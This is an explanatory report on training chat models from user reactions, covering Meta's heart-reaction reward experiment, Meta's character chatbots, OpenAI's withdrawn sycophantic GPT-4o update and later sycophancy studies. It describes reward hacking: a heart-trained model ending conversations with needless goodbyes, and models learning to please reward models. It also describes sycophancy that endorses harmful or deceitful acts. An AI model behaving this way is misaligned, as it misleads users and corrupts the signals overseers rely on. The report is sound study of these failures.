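Praise is also a flawed signal. In both LMSYS and WildChat, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read the conversations and found that users tended to praise models for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing.

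The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared a trained model with the same model before training. Liu and colleagues compared replies informed by complaints with fresh replies from GPT-4o mini, which was much stronger than the models they were training. Learning from complaints can improve a model and still work less well than copying a stronger one, but a company whose model is already among the strongest can't rely on copying.

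Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argued that the evaluation method also hides the value of feedback. Alongside the deliberately damaged answers, they tested 1,000 real examples of feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 89% of these cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet an AI judge that compared the two revisions without access to the complaint tended to prefer the one written without feedback.

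The researchers then looked only at real cases where the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem and the one written without it had not. The judge chose the corrected answer 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Models seem to have trouble recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves. The judge also appeared to favour changes of style, which were more common in revisions written without feedback. The AlpacaEval gains in the earlier experiment could therefore also partly reflect a style that AI judges like.

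This evidence is much stronger for the artificial errors than for real conversations. An AI system also judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its verdicts agreed closely with a human check on the artificial errors (0.81 on the same scale as before) but only weakly on real feedback (0.24). The researchers tested revisions without training any models, so they haven't shown that biased judging explains the losses on WildBench. They had also filtered out feedback that reflected personal taste, keeping only the 48% of real examples judged useful to everyone who might ask the same question. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that unfiltered feedback is noisy.

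### Separating corrections from preferences

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, treat this mixture as the central problem. In a single message, a user can correct a fact, ask for an analogy from cooking and request an unrelated poem. Kleine Buening's method feeds the whole message to the model and lets it affect every token. Li and colleagues first split the message into parts and compare each part with the original task.

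They label a part "Fix" if every valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, as with a factual correction or a length limit the user had already set. They label it "Spec" if only some valid answers would satisfy it, as with the cooking analogy. Anything unrelated, contradictory or too vague to act on is "Null". In the pasta example, "make it vegan" is a Spec, while "you left out the cooking time" would probably be a Fix.

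Only Fixes change the model's default behaviour. The researchers apply a version of the same self-distillation method to these, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. A separate component learns from Specs. It reads the request and the model's draft reply, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a refinement that suits the context. Nulls produce no update. Li and colleagues report strong performance on two benchmarks, one of which uses simulated feedback.

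The approach depends on correct labels, and the model being trained assigns them. If the model wrongly treats a statement as true, it may also mislabel the message that corrects it. The boundary between Fix and Spec can also be unclear, because people leave out requirements that seem obvious to them. For example, a lawyer who asks for a summary may regard a formal tone as part of the task.

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps each person's feedback separate. It treats a single follow-up as weak evidence, since it may reflect a new topic, a factual correction or a passing wish. But someone who asks for shorter answers in many unrelated conversations probably prefers them in general.

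Their method, also called UPSHIFT, works with activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. For each conversation, it subtracts the activations for the first reply from those for a reply written after feedback. It averages these differences over all the user's conversations and adds a scaled-down version of the average to the model's activations when that user asks something new. The model's weights never change, so one user's taste doesn't affect the replies other users get.

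The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, with 60 conversations each. A language model that knew the user's profile then compared answers on new topics. The best version of UPSHIFT raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five.

Much of this improvement may not have come from personalization. In a check on five users, the correct user's average beat other users' averages by only about 32 to 72 points on the same model. The profiles also didn't include what kind of answers people liked, so both the simulated users and the judge had to guess.

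These methods differ mainly in how widely they apply what they learn from one message. Kleine Buening's simulated user had a stable taste, which a model serving only that person could safely learn as a default, but the same update would be a mistake in a model that serves millions. Pooling messages from many people favours what they have in common, such as a dislike of factual errors. A model can instead learn one person's habits by averaging over their conversations, but this requires the company to link conversations to an individual and helps little with new users.

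### Conversations that end without another message

All of these methods need the user to write again, so they get no feedback on the last reply in any conversation. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm assumes that the conversation continues after the reply, and they discarded about 6,000 of their 20,000 conversations because there was no follow-up. For the same reason, Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded about two-thirds of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M from their 2024 search.

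When a user doesn't write again, the last reply may have solved the problem or the user may have given up, and the text of the log looks the same in both cases. Suppose 100 people ask for a shorter cover letter. Sixty are satisfied and leave, 15 give up and leave, and 25 write again, 20 of them to complain. Complaints make up 80% of the follow-ups even though most people got what they wanted. If an update then makes the model so frustrating that ten of the people who would have complained give up instead, the number of complaints halves and the product appears to have improved. Any measure based on complaints has this weakness, including the count of dissatisfied follow-ups that Cursor's makers use.

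The gap also means that a model learns nothing from a reply so good that the user had nothing to add, or so bad that the user saw no point in continuing. The errors that get feedback are the ones users notice and think the model can fix.

To correct for this gap, as search engineers did for unseen results, a company would need to know how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users each are to write another message. It can't learn this from the conversations alone. It could ask a random sample of users whether the last answer helped, though many would close the window without responding.

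## Meta's training on heart reactions

Companies rarely publish how they train on live reactions or how users respond to the resulting models. Han and colleagues reported both for Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart and used it to train two versions of the chat model. They then tested these on real users against a version trained without the reward model.

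### Why hearts

The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to people continuing to use the product. They compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. For each new user, they measured the share of first-day replies that got each reaction and checked whether the person was active between days 8 and 14. They analysed the link with logistic regression, which relates several factors to the odds of an outcome, and controlled for variables including how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

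A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of a user returning. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The odds are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning. If 40% of users return, the odds are 0.67. Raising them by 8% gives 0.72, a return rate of about 42%.

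An increase of ten percentage points is very large for a reaction that people leave on 0.1% of messages. The most successful version in Meta's live test raised the share of messages that received a heart by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, the regression implies that this would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

The regression also doesn't show that hearts, or the replies that earn them, cause people to return. Someone who already likes the assistant may leave more hearts and come back more often, whatever it writes. Controlling for the number of prompts doesn't remove this difference between people.

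A study of Pinterest, an app that recommends images, shows how misleading such correlations can be. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that preceded a change from occasional to regular use. Days with many clicks seemed to be a good sign, but the raw count mostly reflected how much people browsed. When the researchers divided clicks by the number of images shown and compared the result with each person's usual rate, clicking became a bad sign. Saving an image was a good sign under both methods.

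Meta ran an experiment that could have shown whether a version that earns more hearts also brings more people back, but the paper reports the effect on hearts and not on user return.

### What the reward model learned

The reward model started as Llama 3 8B, a small open model made by Meta. Given up to ten turns of a conversation, the user's latest prompt and the reply, it estimated the probability that the reply would get a heart.

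A random sample of one million replies would contain only about 1,000 hearts. The researchers therefore built a training set of one million examples in which 100,000 had hearts, raising the share from 0.1% to 10%. This gave the model many more positive examples, but it also inflated its probabilities. If the sampling didn't otherwise favour particular kinds of reply, a score s on the resampled data corresponds to a real probability p as follows:

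$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{0.001/0.999}{0.10/0.90}\approx\frac{s}{1-s}\times 0.009$$

A score of 50% therefore means a probability of about 0.9% in real traffic, a score of 10% means 0.1%, and a score of 90% means 7.5%. The correction never changes which of two replies ranks higher, so the model's scores can still be used to choose between them.

The model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Its scores were only weakly related to reply length. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

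They also checked how much accuracy a reward model loses by learning from single reactions instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of paired replies, kept one reply from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two replies than one trained on the full pairs. However, this experiment used annotators' judgements, which are more consistent than heart reactions.

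Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to replies that correctly declined a dangerous request. The researchers tried using a small safety classifier to remove the examples that caused this, but it barely helped. They kept the examples and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

### Predicting hearts before release

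The reward model could also help decide which models to release. For ten earlier chat models, the researchers averaged its scores on replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared each average with the change in the rate of heart reactions in that model's A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.80 to 0.99.

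None of the ten models had been trained to earn hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and their scores could reflect real differences in how people responded. A strong correlation under those conditions doesn't guarantee that the score will stay reliable once models are trained to raise it.

Han and colleagues suggested that they could predict how any new model would affect heart reactions. More recent work at Meta gives reason for caution, although it concerns a different behaviour. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to estimate whether a user would start another session within six hours. They then compared its predictions with measured engagement in eight later experiments, which contained 113 comparisons between versions of an assistant.

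In 31 comparisons, the classifier confidently favoured one version and the live test significantly favoured the other. All 31 were among the 35 comparisons between models of different capability levels. The classifier made no such errors in the 78 comparisons between models of the same level. A formula that combined the classifier's score with other information, including capability level, made no such errors at all, though its small advantage over the classifier among same-level models could be due to chance.

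Meta's engineers use the combined score to choose which candidates to test live. They don't train on it. The paper warns that engagement is not the same as user welfare, since someone may come back within six hours because the assistant helped or because they still need an answer.

### Three versions of the model

For the heart experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with three reward models. The helpfulness model learned from annotators' comparisons of replies, the safety model from annotators' judgements of harmful content, and the third from heart reactions. For each prompt, the chat model wrote four replies, a reward model picked the best, and training made similar replies more likely. A Kullback–Leibler penalty limited how far the chat model could move from its starting point.

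The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. The table shows the weights and the results.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
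| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Hearts per million replies in live use | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. If the helpfulness scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's deficit of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version.

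The loss in helpfulness may seem surprising, because the researchers found that hearts and helpfulness usually went together. Their explanation is that a fixed amount of training can change the model only so much, so training it to get more hearts leaves less room to improve helpfulness.

Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version, but tripling the weight on hearts caused no further increase. The safety reward didn't fully offset the preference for replies that grant a request, even though it had three times the weight of hearts in one version and equal weight in the other.

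### The live test

The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least one million prompts for each. The moderate version earned 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. The aggressive version earned 28% more, or about 1,280 hearts per million replies compared with about 1,000 for the baseline.

The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain is about 0.7% to 18.7%, and for the aggressive version's about 18.7% to 37.4%. These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic person can leave several hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider. If this grouping increased the variance by 17%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant, while the aggressive version's would remain significant under a much larger increase.

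The reward model's average heart scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the live heart rates. Both predictions fall within the margins of error, so the test doesn't clearly show whether training made the reward model less accurate.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Reply length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which were already among the types of conversation with the most hearts. Training on hearts therefore gives these users a large influence on how the assistant talks to everyone, including people who use it for tasks such as shortening a cover letter.

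### How the model learned to say goodbye

The aggressive version also began to end conversations that users hadn't finished. The paper gives enough detail to trace how this reward hacking developed.

People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation. The assistant's last message in such a conversation tends to be a farewell, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The training data recorded which replies got hearts, but not whether people were reacting to the farewell or to earlier help, so the reward model learned to give farewells high scores.

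During training, the chat model wrote four replies to each prompt. If one of them said goodbye and the others asked a question or continued the discussion, the farewell could score highest. Repeating this over thousands of training steps made farewells more common, even when the user didn't want to leave. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model could not directly penalize needless goodbyes on the prompts used for hearts.

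The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye after every message. In another example, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline replied with sympathy and asked what was on their mind. The reply with the higher heart score left out the question, said tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources.

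The extra goodbyes probably didn't produce much of the 28% gain. They appeared in about 2% more of the replies, and a goodbye normally doubles the chance of a heart, so they would raise the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. There is no simple way to count replies that are warmer than the situation deserves, as there is for replies containing "bye".

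### Limiting the reward

The simplest remedy is a smaller weight. Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a reasonable compromise because it received more hearts with little loss of helpfulness and didn't say goodbye repeatedly. But the share of its replies containing "bye" still almost tripled. Finding an acceptable weight also means training several versions and checking them for faults, and these checks only cover faults that somebody has already thought of.

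The researchers propose replacing the weighted sum with a constraint, so that a reply's score for hearts counts only if the reply is helpful enough. Suppose one reply answers a question and gets 2 for helpfulness and 1 for hearts, while another says a warm goodbye and gets 1 for helpfulness and 4 for hearts. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, the goodbye scores higher, 1.9 to 1.7. If replies need at least 1.5 for helpfulness, the goodbye is ruled out regardless of its score for hearts.

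The constraint would still allow a goodbye when the user was clearly leaving, because the goodbye would then count as helpful. But the constraint works only if the helpfulness model gives faulty replies low scores, and a flattering reply that also answers the question could pass. The paper doesn't test this remedy and leaves it to future work.

Another approach is to predict many behaviours instead of one. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, trained a model to predict 39 signals, including whether the user would gain an insight, complain, stop talking or return in the following days. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of weighting these signals. For each message from a simulated user, they generated four replies and chose the one with the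 best weighted score. A separate model then predicted whether the user would return.

Choosing replies for predicted return alone raised the final return estimate by 0.78 percentage points, and a combination of 26 signals raised it by 1.54 points. Choosing replies that users would agree with raised it by 1.47 points, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Zhu and colleagues regard this as sycophancy. If real users behave similarly, a company that checks only whether people return could miss the problem.

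The researchers then trained a model on the combined score and tested it for three weeks with about 6,700 users per version. The share of users who returned after seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the existing model, and users also expressed more insight and positive feeling. The heart experiment lacks comparable evidence on whether users return. But the researchers didn't test simpler rewards on real users, so the evidence that the combined score works better than those rewards comes only from simulations.

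### Meta's character chatbots

Another Meta team became more sceptical of training directly on reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper appeared after the heart study, but the model's public versions date from July 2024 to April 2025.

The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue within ten minutes. They found several reasons not to use these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question but gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, which made long answers look better than questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team call this "ending bias" and link it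 to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

Romantic role-play and image requests had very different ratios of positive to negative reactions, so a reward model could base a reply's score on the type of conversation instead of the reply's quality. Reward models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continuation, which they used as extra scores when ranking candidate replies. The best candidates became examples for fine-tuning. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, whose quality the team could control more closely.

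Hiding an unwanted habit from the reward model did not always prevent it. In one experiment, the researchers deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The chat model's emoji use still rose from an average of 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. This copying may also help explain why Meta AI kept saying goodbye once it had started.

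A reward model trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 chose the better reply 72.5% of the time on data from that period, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three batches. Adding new comparisons restored its accuracy on newer conversations.

Version 12 was trained too hard on such a reward. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but on internal test conversations it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the share of people using the chatbots hardly changed, and activity among those users fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to score well on the reward model instead of pleasing users.

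## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Meta's needless goodbyes appeared only in experimental versions of its assistant, but OpenAI released a comparable fault to everyone who used ChatGPT's default model. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. The model replied that the idea had potential.

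OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published that week. In the longer post of 2 May, which also explains how it updates its models, OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

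### The role of the thumbs reward

In the first post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the second, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

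OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs reward probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but such changes can favour flattery when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. The candid reply still leads by 0.6 points with any one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points and training makes it more likely. Measuring sycophancy after each change might have revealed the shrinking lead, but OpenAI's launch process included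 no such measurement.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report a simpler internal diagnosis, that the company had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's posts include neither the weights nor an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs reward contributed. It is also unclear how new this use of thumbs ratings was, because OpenAI describes them in the first post as one of the signals it uses to teach its models but presents the thumbs reward in the second as an addition.

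Research on other models also suggests caution about blaming user preferences alone. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before preference training, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. These models learned from published datasets, so the results don't show what live thumbs ratings would do. But they are consistent with OpenAI's account, in which the model already tended towards sycophancy, and one reward restrained that tendency while another strengthened it.

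### How the update passed its checks

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, although its published model guidelines explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so a model that told an ordinary person that a bad plan was brilliant could pass all of them.

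Such a test was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, according to the company. The newspaper's sources describe a clearer warning. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found HH too eager to continue conversations and validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had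 set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but agree that OpenAI followed favourable numbers over expert judgement. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become, by April 2025, an important measure among the "usage patterns" that OpenAI compares in its A/B tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. However, as Chai's experiments illustrated, a higher return rate doesn't show why people came back.

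The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH, the withdrawn update, was the default for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over weeks or months. Individual cases also don't establish how often a chatbot causes a crisis rather than failing to interrupt one.

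### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

An A/B test can tell a company whether a new version causes more approval. It can't tell the company whether the model deserves it.

Suppose that in 10% of conversations an honest answer would disappoint the user, perhaps because they asked about a bad business plan. The old version is candid and gets a thumbs-up in 40% of ratings there. The new version praises the plan and gets 80%. In the other 90% of conversations, both versions get 70%. Overall approval rises from 67% to 71%, so the fault looks like a four-point improvement.

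A version that stayed candid could produce the same result by giving better answers in the other conversations, raising approval there from 70% to just over 74%. The test would not distinguish this improvement from flattery. Adding more users would only make the company more certain of the four-point gain. Breaking the results down by topic could make matters worse, because the new version would appear to have improved most on business plans. If the model became better at flattery, raising approval of its answers about business plans to 90%, its overall score would rise to 72%.

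If a company tests five versions of a model that differ in how much they flatter, and releases the one with the highest user approval, it selects for flattery even if it never trained on thumbs ratings. OpenAI both trained on thumbs ratings and used user approval to choose which version to release. Measuring how often users return doesn't solve this if they come back for the praise, and an average can also hide a model that manipulates a small group of susceptible users.

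The company needs at least one measure that flattery doesn't improve. For example, it could give both versions a set of plans that experts have judged to be bad and count how often each version recommends them. It would also have to decide beforehand that a poor result can stop the launch. Otherwise, people could set the result aside, as they did with the expert testers' concerns.

There are several possible reasons why HH did well in the test and then annoyed so many people. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, whose opinions have little effect on an average. People may also enjoy praise in one reply but tire of it over several days, or value it less once they learn that everyone else is getting it. OpenAI has not published data that would distinguish between these explanations.

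### The study in Science

Myra Cheng and colleagues examined people's responses to sycophancy more directly in a study published in Science in March 2026. They first measured how often models take the user's side. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they tested 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on three sets of prompts. The first contained general questions about relationships and other personal matters. The second contained 2,000 prompts based on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the consensus among other users was that the poster had behaved badly. The third set described thousands of harmful acts, some of them deceitful or illegal.

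On the first two sets, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did. They endorsed the harmful behaviour in the third set 47% of the time. On the Reddit posts, they sided with the poster 51% of the time, according to KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, an NPR report on the study. The researchers had picked posts on which the human verdict went against the poster, so the figure shows that models often disagree with a crowd of strangers on the internet, who may be harsher than a friend.

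The models rarely said outright that a user was right. In one prompt, the user had pretended to be unemployed for two years to their girlfriend. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Neutral, academic wording like this may make the endorsement harder to notice.

In the second part of the study, more than 2,400 people talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Some discussed dilemmas taken from Reddit. About 800 others discussed a conflict from their own lives in which they might have been at fault, and then wrote a letter to the other person. Those who discussed their own conflicts with the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were right than those who did so with the non-sycophantic one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, try to repair the situation or change their behaviour.

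Yet participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic model with similar questions. They also rated the two models as equally objective. If ChatGPT users respond the same way, an A/B test based on approval or return visits will favour the sycophantic version, and asking users whether the model seemed biased won't reveal the fault.

The experiment measured what people said they were willing to do after a brief conversation. It doesn't show whether they later apologised, or whether months of affirmation would change what they want from a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also point out that it compared two kinds of AI and had no group that decided without AI. Some of the difference may therefore come from the non-sycophantic model making people less sure of themselves. That would still be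 a reason to prefer that model, but it would mean the sycophantic one did less damage than the comparison suggests.

### Limits to the demand for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann included the missing comparison in their experiment. They gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, talk to an ordinary model, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

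The ordinary model was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points. Even so, talking to the ordinary model brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in its replies outweighed the bias. The extra sycophancy weakened this effect, but it didn't push people detectably further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

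Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weak. A company that made its model much more flattering might therefore lose users' approval.

This conflicts with the Science study less than it appears to. Cheng and colleagues compared ratings from people who had talked to a sycophantic model with ratings from people who had talked to a non-sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared their more sycophantic version with a model that already flattered people. Users could like some validation but dislike a lot of it. The kind of question also matters, because someone deciding how to invest has a reason to want accurate advice, whereas someone who has quarrelled with a friend may mainly want to hear that the friend was at fault.

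Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already provide about as much validation as users want. If so, a company that pursues users' approval would not make its model absurdly flattering, but it would also be reluctant to make the model less sycophantic than users like. The level users like best could still make them less willing to apologise.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI announced that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the evidence came only from expert judgement or indirect measurements. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its A/B tests, explain even small updates in its release notes, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In the first post, it had said it would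 change how it uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

A system prompt is easy to change but influences a model less than training does. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company generated replies to conversations resembling real ones, scored each reply for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, a random sample showed 69% less sycophancy in replies to free users and 75% less in replies to paying users.

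These A/B tests avoided the earlier mistake by measuring sycophancy itself as well as what users thought of the replies. But OpenAI both trained the model to reduce a sycophancy score and reported the results. If its scoring method misses subtle flattery, the model could have learned to use that instead.

An independent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), also found a substantial improvement. A language model played users with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or grand scientific ideas. Research assistants copied its messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website and graded the replies over 20 exchanges. Across 14 scenarios, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour per reply as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, harmful advice, escalation and support for delusions. The average intensity of sycophancy alone fell by about half, from 1.66 for GPT-4o to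 0.78 for GPT-5, according to figures that *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) takes from the audit.

Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Their audit was small, and the two graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours. They also found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, which software developers use, than on the website. Most researchers test models through the API, so their results may not describe what ordinary ChatGPT users see.

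OpenAI released a further update in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. This figure covers only responses to people in distress, not sycophancy in general.

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, that October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" in response to competition, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI now lets people choose between several personalities, including candid and friendly ones. It also still learns from users'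 behaviour. For example, it trains the software that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a message partly on when users switch models and which replies they prefer.

More recent models still give in to pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in September 2026 on conversations in which a simulated user pressed for a particular answer over five messages. An AI judge found sycophancy in 27.4% of the relevant conversations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The other models ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios were designed to provoke failure, so these figures don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. GPT-4o wasn't tested, so they also can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved.

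The same test measured whether models responded appropriately to users' feelings. When the researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell to 3.1%, but cold or dismissive treatment of users rose from 0.9% to 15.5% of the conversations designed to test for it. A company that checked only for sycophancy would miss the added coldness, as OpenAI missed sycophancy when it checked for approval. A third set of instructions asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

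## Cursor's retraining of its coding models within hours

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, while Cursor, an AI code editor, has released several versions of a model in one day, each trained on programmers' reactions to the one before. Cursor's engineers have published the clearest account of near-continuous updating. It covers the models Tab, which suggests changes as people type, and Composer, which carries out whole tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug. All the performance figures for both models come from Cursor.

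### When Tab should suggest something

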